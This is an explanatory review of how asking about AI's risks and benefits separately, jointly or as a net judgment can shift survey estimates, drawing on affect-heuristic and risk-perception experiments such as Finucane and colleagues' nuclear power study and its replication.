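# Asking About AI's Risks and Benefits Separately or Jointly: Effects on the Estimates

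## What does it mean to ask about AI's risks and benefits separately or jointly?

Survey researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a person's judgment by asking a question. Some surveys and forecasting studies on artificial intelligence (AI) ask only about its harms, some only about its benefits, some about both in turn, and some for a single judgment of the balance. The choice matters when weighing AI's expected harms against its expected benefits, because the two estimates often come from different questions and different people. If people judge a harm to be larger when nobody has mentioned the benefits, the comparison will be biased.

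In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) draw on a database of about 1,800 such questions, which pollsters and academics asked in 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. They warn that the results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

### Five kinds of question

Three surveys cover the main formats. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), US adults rated AI's risks and benefits in separate questions. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also a US poll, includes a net question, a single question about the balance of risks and benefits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and used two probability formats. Respondents gave the probability of one event in a single-outcome question, and divided 100% among all outcomes from best to worst in a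 full-range question.

| Kind of question | What it asks | How people answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | How high are "the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for society as a whole"? | Five steps from "very high" to "very low" | Pew Research Center |
| Benefit rating | The same, with "benefits" in place of "risks" | The same five steps | Pew Research Center |
| Net question | Which statement about AI's benefits and drawbacks for society comes closest to your view? | Five statements, from benefits that "greatly outweigh the drawbacks" to the reverse | YouGov |
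| Single-outcome question | How probable are "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | A percentage | Grace and colleagues |
| Full-range question | If high-level machine intelligence exists one day, how good or bad will its long-run impact on humanity be? | Percentages for five outcomes, adding to 100% | Grace and colleagues |

"High-level machine intelligence" here means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The five outcomes are "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the last. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports answers from a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that used the same five categories.

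Each kind of question has variants. The net question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2024) is whether AI is more likely to "harm you than benefit you" or the reverse, so it is about the respondent, not society. The same questionnaire has single-outcome questions that are answered in words instead of numbers. Respondents rated how likely AI was, from "extremely likely" to "not at all likely", to "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years and to "make humans more productive". Single-outcome questions can therefore be about benefits, although the famous ones are about harms.

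### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

A survey can ask each respondent to judge only the risks or only the benefits (separate elicitation), or ask the same respondent to judge both (joint elicitation). Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, compared the two directly, though not for AI. They randomly assigned 602 Swedish adults to three groups and used a list of 64 activities, including reading, vaccination and skydiving. One group rated the risk of every activity from 1 to 7, another rated the benefit of every activity, and the third filled in both questionnaires, with half of them starting with risk.

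The terms come from research on choice, where "joint evaluation" means seeing two options side by side and "separate evaluation" means seeing one in isolation. People sometimes reverse their preferences between those two conditions. The Swedish experiment instead varied whether participants judged one attribute or two, and all of them saw all 64 options. Asking whether AI seems riskier to someone who has just rated nuclear power would test the effect of seeing other options, but it would not show what happens when the benefit question is removed.

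Pew Research Center elicited its two AI ratings jointly, since it asked everyone in the sample for both. However, it randomized the order, and the data file records it. People who were asked about risk first rated it before they reached the benefit question, so their risk ratings are fairly close to separately elicited ones. They are not fully separate because everyone had already said, near the start of the questionnaire, whether AI made them more excited or more concerned.

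Some designs are harder to classify. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel polls AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public in waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a wave from May and June 2026 that covered AI's major risks and left the benefits for the next wave. It included a single-outcome question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The previous wave included a forecast of AI's overall impact on human society by 2040, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panelists who take part in every wave will have judged both risks and benefits, so the design is technically joint, but they are shown only one side at a time.

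Joint elicitation also differs from a net question. When respondents rate risks and benefits individually, the analyst has no agreed way to weigh the two ratings, because a "high" for both does not show which is greater. With a net question, respondents do the weighing themselves, but their answers do not show how large they expect the risks or benefits to be. Someone who expects enormous benefits and enormous harms, and someone who expects little of either, could both tell YouGov that the two sides are about equal. This matters in practice because Dreksler and colleagues find that many respondents express positive and negative sentiments at once.

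The remaining contrast is between one outcome's probability and a whole distribution. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% has left 90% for everything else, but a single-outcome question never makes them look at the 90%. In a full-range question each point they give to catastrophe has to come out of some other outcome. (The full-range question has a net judgment built into it as well. To put 40% on "on balance good", a person must first decide what would count as good on balance.)

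Whether questions are asked separately or jointly doesn't depend on who answers them. Grace and colleagues assigned each participant the full-range question and one of three single-outcome questions, both of which covered outcomes as bad as extinction. The same person therefore considered catastrophe both alongside all the other outcomes and by itself in one survey.

### Gross judgments and netting

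A gross judgment is an estimate of harms or benefits alone, without subtracting one from the other. Researchers who want gross judgments have to ask for them explicitly. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated a 1978 study in which some people judged only the benefits of 30 activities and technologies and others judged only the risks. They reminded the benefit group that swimmers sometimes drown, but told them to set such harms aside and estimate "the gross benefits, not the net benefits". They gave the risk group the corresponding instruction to estimate risks without considering benefits.

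Pew Research Center asks people to rate AI's risks and benefits without any such instruction. A respondent who calls the risks "medium" may think the harms are moderate, or she may think they are large but lower her rating because she expects better medicine to make up for some of them. Lowering it this way is netting, which means subtracting some of the benefit when the question is only about risk, or some of the risk when the question is only about benefit.

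Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, inferred that people subtract benefits when they rate risks. They reanalysed average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities and found that those with larger perceived benefits got lower risk ratings, even after allowing for the number of deaths people expected from each. They concluded that risk ratings are "net rather than gross indicators of harm". The inference is reasonable but indirect, because nobody observed respondents subtracting benefits, and the averages would look much the same if people rated the things they liked as both safer and more useful.

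### Ratings and probabilities are different quantities

A rating on a scale from 1 to 7 has no unit, so Gregory and Mendelsohn caution against treating a score of 6 as three times a score of 2. It is also unclear what the rating reflects. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, they noted that a scenario might earn concern because it was disastrous, likely, or both, and that they could not tell which from the answers. Some rating scales carry more information. Fox-Glassman and Weber had participants give the least beneficial item a 10 and rate the others relative to it, so that a 20 meant twice the benefit, but this scale still measures the size of a benefit and not its likelihood.

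A probability refers to a stated event and has to follow certain rules. An event cannot be less probable than any one of the ways it could happen. The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes must add to 100%, so someone who gives 70% to a good outcome and 70% to a bad one has made a mistake if only one of them can happen. Ratings don't have to follow such rules, so someone can rate both AI's risks and its benefits at 7 without contradiction.

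Findings about ratings therefore may not apply to probability estimates, or vice versa. For example, even if an experiment showed that people rate AI's risks the same whether or not they also rate its benefits, the probability they give for extinction could still change when the other possible outcomes are not listed.

### What "inflated" can mean

People who say that a question inflates the estimate of AI's risks may have any of three things in mind.

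People who say that a question's format inflates an estimate may mean that the estimate is higher than it would have been under another format. An experimenter can check this by giving different formats to random halves of a sample, as Grace and colleagues did for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. The 50% point was 17 years away when they fixed the probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities. A gap this wide shows that the format affects the estimate, but not which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which is, and they gave the two equal weight.

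Such a check requires random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the extinction question for an audience at Harvard University, whose median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The new format used bands instead of free numbers and added a qualification to the wording. But the audience had also chosen to come to an event about AI risk, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap the format explains.

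"Inflated" may also mean inconsistent with the person's other answers. If, under the same assumptions about which AI gets built, someone gives a 10% probability to extinction from AI but only 5% to all extremely bad outcomes, including extinction, at least one answer must change. This check works well for probabilities but poorly for ratings, because few rules govern how ratings must relate to each other. Like comparing formats, it shows that there is an error but not where it is.

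"Overestimate" may also mean to estimate something as higher than it really is. Analysts can check judgments about the risks of bicycles or surgery against records of deaths, but advanced AI has no such record. Seeing how the future turns out would not settle the matter either, since a 5% forecast is not wrong merely because the event fails to happen. Forecasts of smaller and nearer events will build up a track record in time. Until then, researchers can test only whether question formats produce different answers and whether a person's own answers are inconsistent. No survey can establish that people's estimates of the risk of advanced AI are higher than the true risk.

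### Three rival predictions

If a survey drops its benefit question and asks only about the risks of AI, the average risk estimate could rise, fall, or stay the same. Psychology gives reasons to expect each outcome.

Asking about risks alone raises the estimated risk if people answer from whatever comes to mind. A question about risks makes them think of job losses, fraud and loss of control, but not of benefits such as new medicines. In a joint survey, the benefit question would remind them of those benefits and so lower their estimates of the risk. People who complain that surveys about AI catastrophe exaggerate the risk usually assume this.

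If people subtract AI's benefits from its risks, they will rate the risks lower when asked about risks alone than when asked about both. A respondent who thinks well of AI overall, and who gets only a risk question, has nowhere else to record the benefits, so he lowers his risk rating. If he also gets a benefit question, he can record them there, and his risk rating can rise towards what it would be without the subtraction. Gregory and Mendelsohn's regressions make this plausible, but they did not compare the two question formats.

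Under the affect heuristic, people judge both risk and benefit from an overall sense that a thing is good or bad, and the thought of AI brings up that sense whichever question they are reading. If this feeling drives both answers, it should hardly matter whether the same person gives them. Skagerlund and colleagues built their experiment around this idea.

All three predictions also apply to benefits asked about alone, with risks and benefits swapped. They are harder to tell apart than they look, because the affect heuristic predicts an unchanged average, but the average could also stay the same if some respondents forgot the benefits, others netted them out, and the two effects cancelled. The predictions also apply less evenly to probabilities than to ratings. A cure for cancer is no reason to think extinction less likely, so respondents should rarely net benefits against risks when asked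 about the probability of a single outcome. Forgetting the alternatives, however, could distort those answers as much as any others.

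## How are judgments of risk and benefit related?

Two of these predictions, netting and the affect heuristic, assume that people's view of a thing's benefits affects how risky they say it is. If so, the two ratings should tend to move in opposite directions. Psychologists check this with a correlation, a number from −1 to +1. It is close to −1 if things with higher benefit ratings nearly always have lower risk ratings, close to 0 if neither rating helps predict the other, and close to +1 if they rise together. A negative correlation is also called an inverse correlation.

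### The 1978 study

The literature usually starts with a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, which Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated. The original study recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon. Later papers often cite it as early evidence of an inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. For example, *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) lists it among studies in which, for many hazards, the more benefit people saw, the less risk they saw.

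That reading appears to be mistaken. Fischhoff's team reported little systematic relationship between perceived risks and perceived benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no systematic relationship in 2013 (the correlation was about +0.07), and they describe their result as consistent with the original. People also ranked the 30 items in much the same order in both studies, 35 years apart (the rankings correlated at 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks), so a strong inverse correlation in 1978 is unlikely.

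The 2013 averages show why the correlation was so weak. With each participant's lowest item set at 10, vaccinations averaged 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, and smoking averaged 13 for benefit and 56 for risk, which fits the inverse pattern. But surgery (75 and 45), police work (61 and 54) and fire fighting (59 and 56) were high on both, and food coloring (17 and 17) was low on both. The correlation also depends heavily on which items are included. Calculated from the same averages without handguns and smoking, it is about +0.27.

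The 1978 team did find a link between benefit and the risk people would accept. Participants said how many times safer each item should be, or how many times riskier it could be, and the researchers adjusted its perceived risk accordingly. For example, in the 2013 data, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and the people who had judged risks wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was about 6.3. In 1978, acceptable risk correlated with perceived benefit at 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among people who had judged benefits, which suggested that people would accept more risk from more useful things. Fox-Glassman and Weber could not reproduce this result. Their correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither statistically significant.

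### Later studies of people who judged both

Later studies switched to asking about risk and benefit jointly, and they found a more negative relationship between the two, though not always. In *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* (1984), 159 people judged 15 health-related items. Their judgments of risk and benefit rose together for some items and moved in opposite directions for others.

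In a 1994 study, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked the inverse correlation to people's overall opinion of each activity. According to Finucane and colleagues, people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

### Three levels of correlation

Researchers can calculate a correlation between risk and benefit at three levels:

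- **Across item means.** Average everyone's ratings of each item, then ask whether the items with higher average benefit have lower average risk.
- **Within one person.** Take one person's ratings of all the items and ask whether she rates the more beneficial ones as less risky.
- **Across people for one item.** Take a single item and ask whether the people who see more benefit in it see less risk.

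The 1978 study and its replication can provide only the first of these, because no participant judged both risk and benefit. A poll about AI alone has just one item, so it can provide only the last.

The relationship between risk and benefit judgments can differ between levels. In this invented example, three people rate three items from 1 to 7. Each cell shows the benefit rating, then the risk rating.

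| | Vaccines | Cars | Cigarettes | Correlation within the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 6 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 6, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 4, 2 | 6, 6 | 2, 4 | +0.5 |
| Mean | 5.3, 2.7 | 4, 4 | 2.7, 5.3 | |
| Correlation across people | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | |

The correlation across the item means is −1. But nobody's own ratings have a correlation below −0.5, Carla's correlate positively, and for every item the people who see more benefit also see more risk. A reader who saw only the means would wrongly conclude that these three people think of risk and benefit as opposites.

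Averaging does this because it keeps what people agree on and cancels out their individual differences. All three see vaccines as more beneficial and less risky than cigarettes, so the means show the same pattern. Carla's enthusiasm for cars and Ben's doubts about them offset each other.

A simple example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings is shared with everyone else, and the other half is random and uncorrelated between risk and benefit. If the shared parts of risk and benefit correlate at −0.7, each person's ratings will correlate across items at about −0.7 × ½ = −0.35. Averaging over 26 people divides the variance of the random part by 26, so the item means will correlate at about −0.7 ÷ (1 + 1/26) = −0.67. For a single item, the correlation across people will be zero, because people differ only in the random parts of their ratings.

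Averaging usually makes the correlation across item means look strongest, but only when there is a shared pattern for it to bring out. People who like an item may rate it as safer and more useful than people who dislike it do, while the list contains many items that everyone finds both dangerous and useful. The item means can then show little correlation, even though the ratings within individual items are clearly correlated.

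### The same ratings at all three levels

Finucane and colleagues reported all three levels for one experiment. They had 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items such as cars, chemical plants and solar power. About half the students had no time limit. The others had 5.2 seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep that continued until they answered. The hypothesis was that hurried people would have less opportunity to reason and would have to rely more on an overall feeling, so their risk and benefit ratings would be more inversely correlated.

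| Level | With time pressure | Without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Across the means of all 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across item means, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Within one person, on average (same 21 items) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people for one item, on average | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The item means give the most impressive figures but are the least informative about time pressure, which hardly changed them. Cigarettes, which scored very high on risk and very low on benefit, and solar power, which scored the reverse, also inflated the figures, so the researchers recalculated them without those two items.

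The ratings made without time pressure come close to the simple model above, with a correlation of −0.62 across the comparable item means and −0.33 within the average person. Averaging alone could therefore explain most of the gap between the two figures, so they don't conflict.

Time pressure had its largest effect on correlations computed across people. For alcoholic beverages, the correlation between judged risk and benefit was −0.71 among the hurried students and +0.07 among the others. Under time pressure, 13 of the 23 items had a significant inverse correlation, compared with two without it. This fits poorly with the idea that people deliberately subtract benefits from risks, because subtraction takes time and a deadline should have made it rarer.

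The experiment was small, though. With 28 and 26 students in the two groups, the difference in the within-person correlations only approached statistical significance, and the difference across people was significant for five individual items. Without time pressure, a student's judgment of an item's benefit was only weakly related to her judgment of its risk. Finucane and colleagues note that Alhakami and Slovic had found stronger correlations for many items, and suggest that participants in that study, who worked quickly through a longer set of tasks, may have felt hurried too. They also mention that those participants were American.

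The correlation was −0.75 here and +0.07 in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, but the studies differed in too many other ways to conclude that people tie risk to benefit only when asked about both. The Australian list left out police work, fire fighting and surgery, and those items did much to keep Fox-Glassman and Weber's correlation from being negative. The American participants were also told to judge gross risks and benefits, and to think of risk as the risk of dying. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

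### Are real risks and benefits inversely correlated?

Finucane and colleagues argue that, in reality, more beneficial activities are generally also riskier. Very beneficial activities can be safe or dangerous, they reason, but activities with little benefit are unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned them. If they are right, an inverse correlation between people's judgments of risk and benefit is an obvious mistake.

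Suppose, for example, that every activity has either high or low benefit and either high or low risk, with equal numbers of activities in each of the four combinations. Risk and benefit are then uncorrelated. If governments ban every activity with low benefit and high risk, the correlation among the remaining activities is +0.5, although no activity has become safer or more useful.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's data contain a hint of this. People rated an activity's benefits about 16 points higher for each step up a seven-point scale of how involuntary they thought its risk was. The researchers suggest that society is more willing to impose a risky technology on its members when the benefits are large.

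The argument is plausible, but Finucane and colleagues did not test it against real risks and benefits. Bans are inconsistent, and smoking remains legal in most places. Regulation can also push the correlation the other way, since governments and companies work hardest to make widely used technologies safer. Commercial flying, for example, has had fewer accidents and deaths since the 1970s even as passenger numbers have grown. Researchers also chose the items in these studies rather than sampling human activities at random, and a list with vaccines and antibiotics at one end and cigarettes at the other would produce an inverse correlation even from someone who judged everything accurately.

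### Why an inverse correlation does not prove error

The difficulty goes beyond the true correlation for a particular list, because people who disagree about a single item may also have good reasons for an inverse pattern. Someone who thinks a new drug is well designed will expect it to cure more patients and have fewer side effects, while someone who thinks it is badly designed will expect the reverse. One of them is presumably wrong about the drug, but neither is confusing risk with benefit.

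Netting can also produce the pattern even when people agree about the harm. Suppose two people both rate the gross risk of a technology at 4, but one rates its benefit at 6 and the other at 2. If each subtracts half the benefit from the risk, they will report risks of 1 and 3, so the person who sees more benefit appears to see less risk. Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that Alhakami and Slovic's study could not rule out this explanation.

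Differences in how people use a rating scale can work in the opposite direction and hide a real link. A person who gives high numbers to everything will rate both the risks and the benefits highly, which pushes the correlation across people upwards. The correlation of −0.12 among the unhurried Australian students may therefore understate how far their opinions of a thing affected both answers, but the published correlations do not show by how much.

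Gregory and Mendelsohn's reanalysis partly rules out the innocent explanations, because it allowed for the number of deaths people expected from each item. An increase of one standard deviation in an item's personal benefits, mostly enjoyment, went with a risk rating 0.19 standard deviations lower. An equivalent rise in expected deaths went with an increase about twice that size. The link between benefits and lower risk ratings was considerably stronger for technologies than for consumer products or activities. Since the question was about the risk of dying, enjoyment should have been irrelevant once expected deaths were accounted for. However, the adjustment is only as good as people's estimates of the deaths, and all of these figures come from item means, so they cannot show how any individual judged the risks.

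An inverse correlation also does not show that the average estimate of a risk is too high or too low. If people who like a technology understate its risk by one point and an equal number who dislike it overstate it by one point, the ratings will be inversely correlated but the average risk rating will be right. Adding two points to everyone's risk rating would make the average too high without changing the correlation.

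## Does changing one judgment change the other, and is feeling the reason?

A correlation does not show why the two judgments are related. A more direct test is to change what people believe about a technology's risks, tell them nothing about its benefits, and see whether they rate the benefits differently. Finucane and colleagues did this in the second experiment of their 2000 paper to test the affect heuristic.

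### How the affect heuristic is supposed to work

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person feels, consciously or not, and that marks a thing as positive or negative. This is narrower than emotion in the everyday sense. Affect arises very quickly, and the paper gives the example of how fast readers react to the words "treasure" and "hate".

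The theory has four steps:

1. Over a lifetime, people come to associate good or bad feelings with images and ideas. For nuclear power these might include Chernobyl, cheap electricity and a cooling tower by the motorway.
2. A question about nuclear power brings some of these to mind, along with the feelings attached to them. Finucane and colleagues call this collection the "affective pool".
3. The person gets an overall impression from the pool, favorable or unfavorable.
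4. She answers from that impression. If it is favorable, she rates the risk low and the benefit high, and if it is unfavorable she does the opposite.

Judging by feeling is a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because it takes less effort than weighing pros and cons or searching memory for examples. The theory also claims that the feeling comes first and produces the judgments of both risk and benefit. But someone could instead conclude that a technology is dangerous and useless and then dislike it for that reason, in which case the feeling would match the judgments without having caused them.

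If both judgments come from one impression, information about either should change the other. Reading that the risk is high should lower the perceived benefit, and reading that the risk is low should raise it. Likewise, reading that the benefit is high should lower the perceived risk, and reading that the benefit is low should raise it. If people judged risk and benefit independently, information about one would not change their judgment of the other.

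### The nuclear power experiment

The participants were 213 students at the University of Oregon (the group sizes add up to 219). They rated the risks and benefits to US society of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short passage about each technology, and then repeated the ratings. Finucane and colleagues randomly assigned each student to read passages describing high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. Before the risk groups read their passages, the researchers told them that the technologies also had benefits, but that these would not be discussed for now. They told the benefit groups the same about risks.

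In the high-risk passage on nuclear power, students read about radioactive hazards at every stage from mining to waste storage, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and waste that would need guarding for thousands of years. In the low-risk passage, they read that the industry had a good safety record, that federal regulators were at every plant, and that Three Mile Island had not harmed anyone's health. The high-benefit passage described nuclear power as a source of almost unlimited electricity without oil imports. In the low-benefit passage, students read that nuclear power supplied little of the country's electricity and that wind, solar power and conservation might easily replace it.

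After the low-risk passage, the average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61. The average benefit rating rose almost as much, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the students had read nothing about benefits.

Four kinds of passage and three technologies gave twelve such comparisons. In ten of them, the rating that the passage did not address moved in the predicted direction. The exceptions were the low-benefit passages on nuclear power and food preservatives. Changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.75 across the twelve comparisons. But each comparison averages over more than 50 students, so this correlation, like one across item means, could be strong even if few individuals fitted the pattern.

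The results for individual students were less consistent. Each student read three passages, for a total of 657 trials. In 50% of trials, the student changed the rating the passage addressed in the intended direction. The student left that rating unchanged in 33% and changed it in the wrong direction in 16%. When the passage had its intended effect, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore changed as expected in fewer than a quarter of all trials.

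Still, 45% against 23% is a clear difference, and the tendency is real, though many people did not show it. Random variation between the first and second ratings would have produced about as many moves in one direction as in the other. When the passage failed to shift the rating it addressed, the other rating usually stayed the same too, and when it did move, it went in the predicted direction only slightly more often than in the opposite one (20% against 15%).

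### A larger replication, and a prediction that failed

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the original passages and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The correlation across the twelve comparisons was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one.

They also used mixed-effects models, which account for differences between technologies and for correlation among one person's three answers. In these models, people who read a "high" passage about one attribute ended up about 2.6 points above people who read a "low" one on that attribute, and about 1.2 points below them on the other. This spillover was a little under half the size of the direct effect and was substantial on a 10-point scale.

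The average hides a large difference between risk information and benefit information:

| What people read | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The high-risk and low-risk passages moved benefit ratings 1.75 points apart. The high-benefit and low-benefit passages moved risk ratings only about half a point apart, and all of that came from the high-benefit passages. People who read a low-benefit passage rated the benefit considerably lower, but their risk ratings did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly.

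This pattern probably extends beyond the three technologies. *The role of the affect heuristic and cancer anxiety* (2018) describes an experiment on prostate cancer screening and brain scans for migraine. Information about a test's harms made people think it less beneficial, but information that its benefits were uncertain did not make them think it riskier.

Efendić and colleagues suggest that risks may arouse more feeling than benefits do. Alternatively, people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. Another possible explanation is the wording of the passages. People in the low-benefit group read that nuclear power supplied only a small percentage of the country's electricity, and that natural gas could not do many of the jobs that electricity does. A technology that people use less can do less damage, so a sensible reader might have lowered her estimate of its total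 risk, which would have offset any rise due to a worse impression of the technology.

Some of the other passages also gave readers a reason to infer one rating from the other. For example, less dependence on imported oil is a benefit of nuclear power, but it also removes a risk to US society. Finucane and colleagues tried to write about only one attribute at a time, and assumed that a purely analytical reader would leave the other rating unchanged. But such a reader could make these inferences and change both ratings, so some of the spillover may have come from ordinary reasoning rather than feeling.

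Ratings from people who read about both risks and benefits would be useful, because reading about both is closer to being asked about both. The British sample originally included such a group, 192 people out of 968. Efendić and colleagues excluded it because they could not isolate the effect of one kind of information on the other judgment when people had received both. The article does not report the group's ratings and leaves the details to a supplement.

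The evidence so far suggests that thoughts about risk affect people's benefit ratings more than thoughts about benefit affect their risk ratings. A survey question is a much weaker prompt than a persuasive passage, but if it works the same way, dropping the risk question from a survey should change the remaining rating more than dropping the benefit question would.

### Has anyone shown that feeling is the cause?

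Neither experiment measured how people felt about nuclear power, gas or preservatives. The passages changed one judgment directly and the other indirectly, and the researchers inferred that a feeling connected the two. Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out cognitive strategies. Efendić and colleagues say that their replication provides no evidence about the mechanism.

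An exploratory mediation analysis estimated how much of the passage's effect on the other rating went through the change in the rating the passage addressed. Much of it did, so people who raised their risk rating more also tended to cut their benefit rating more. This could happen if people reasoned from risk to benefit or if a change of feeling moved both ratings at once, and the analysis does not show which happened.

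To show that feeling is the reason for the effect, an experimenter would have to change how people feel about a technology without giving them any information about it, and then find that their ratings of both risk and benefit changed. Part of this has been done. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Winkielman and colleagues in which people saw a smiling face, a frowning face or a polygon for 1/250 of a second, too briefly to recognize it, and then rated how much they liked a Chinese character. They liked the characters more after smiles. This shows that people can attach a feeling to something for no reason, but the participants weren't asked how risky or beneficial the characters seemed.

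In a 2006 study by Keller and colleagues, which Efendić and colleagues cite, photographs of houses in flooded regions raised the perceived risk. Such photographs are unpleasant, but they also show an example of a flood, so they may have raised the perceived risk by reminding people that floods happen.

Evidence from people's moods is mixed and gives the theory little support. In the American half of the replication, participants reported how pleasant they felt at that moment, and the link between the two ratings was somewhat stronger among those who felt better. Earlier work had found that putting people in a bad mood also strengthened the link. The two results may not conflict, because few participants in the replication felt bad.

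Van Schaik, Renaud and colleagues, in *Risk as affect*, also object that earlier research never measured affect. They measured affect, perceived risk and perceived benefit together in two studies of cybersecurity, with 63 and 233 participants, and report evidence that the affect heuristic influences how people perceive risks online. However, a correlation between people's feelings and their judgments would not by itself show which came first.

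A Swedish survey seems at first to contradict the theory that the inverse pattern comes from a quick feeling that replaces analysis. If the theory is right, people who enjoy thinking hard should show less of the pattern. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, expected this but found the reverse. They surveyed 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including pesticides and vaccines, and used a questionnaire to measure how much each person enjoys thinking. Among high scorers, ratings of harm and benefit to humans were inversely correlated, at −0.51 for gene technology in plant breeding and −0.39 for pesticides. Among low scorers, the corresponding correlations were +0.36 and +0.42.

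The positive correlations are probably misleading. On the 11-point scales, the low scorers rated nearly everything at about 7. Pesticides averaged 7.0 for benefit and 7.4 for harm, and vaccination averaged 7.4 and 6.8. The high scorers' averages ranged from 4.4 to 8.7. Many of the low scorers seem to have each used one part of the scale for every item, which pushes the correlation upwards whatever people believe. The questionnaire may also have put such people in the low group. It had 12 statements in favor of thinking hard and 18 against, so anyone who agreed with all 30 would have received a low score. The survey is therefore weak evidence that careless thinkers see risk and benefit as rising together. The result for the high scorers is harder to dismiss, and it shows that enjoying analysis does not remove the inverse pattern.

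### Subtraction

Netting makes the same four predictions as the affect heuristic. Suppose a student thinks the gross risk of nuclear power is 8 and its benefit is 6. When asked about risk, she subtracts a quarter of the benefit and reports 6.5. If she then reads a passage and decides the benefit is really 8, she reports a risk of 6, although her opinion of the danger has not changed. So although the experiment was a good test of whether people judge risk and benefit independently, it could not reliably show whether feeling or subtraction links the two judgments.

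Gregory and Mendelsohn are the main source for the idea that risk ratings are already net of benefits. If they are, an analyst who subtracts benefits from those ratings would count the benefits twice. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that people may not keep risks and benefits in separate mental categories, which is a looser idea than people deliberately subtracting benefits from risks.

Their own results fit a feeling at least as well. Besides perceived risk, they analysed ratings of dread, which came from a question about whether people can think about a hazard calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". Benefits were twice as strongly related to dread as to perceived risk:

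| Rise of one standard deviation in | Change in perceived risk | Change in dread |
|---|---|---|
| Personal benefit | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Economic benefit | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Expected deaths | +0.37 | +0.05 |

(The changes are in standard deviations, with the item's other characteristics held constant.)

Useful and enjoyable things may be less frightening, and some of this may carry over into the risk ratings. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people weighed pros and cons before reporting a gut reaction. The dread question didn't ask them to do that, and they had no obvious reason to. The explanation is only plausible, though, because the ratings are averages across 84 items.

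The explanation that people deliberately subtract benefits from risks fits poorly with the effect of time pressure, and it has two other problems. In the passage experiments, everyone also rated the benefits, so they didn't have to use their risk ratings to account for them. And people who subtract benefits should report more risk after learning that the benefits are small, but that was the one prediction that failed.

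### The word "risky"

Efendić and colleagues raise the possibility that the inverse relationship between judged risk and benefit comes only from the wording of the questions. People may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", in which case the two scales would measure the same opinion in opposite directions.

If someone reads about the benefits of nuclear power and then calls it less risky, the affect heuristic implies that she now expects less harm from it, whereas on the wording account she expects as many accidents as before and is only expressing approval. Asking her how many deaths she expects would help distinguish these accounts, but neither passage experiment included such a question.

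"Risk" and "benefit" cannot be complete synonyms for "bad" and "good", because people who read the low-benefit passages lowered their benefit ratings considerably but did not raise their risk ratings. Gregory and Mendelsohn also used data from a question that defined risk as the risk of dying, and the link with benefits remained. But people can easily forget a definition halfway through a list of 90 items, so wording may well explain part of the pattern in ratings. It should explain much less when people estimate probabilities, because it is difficult to mistake a question about the chance of human extinction for one about whether you like AI.

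### Examples that come to mind

The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, compared it directly with affect. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, such as stomach cancer, homicide and car accidents. For each cause, a computer randomly chose whether to ask them to recall two or eight people they knew of who had died that way, and whether to show an unpleasant picture, for example of a car crash. They then estimated how many Americans die of that cause each year.

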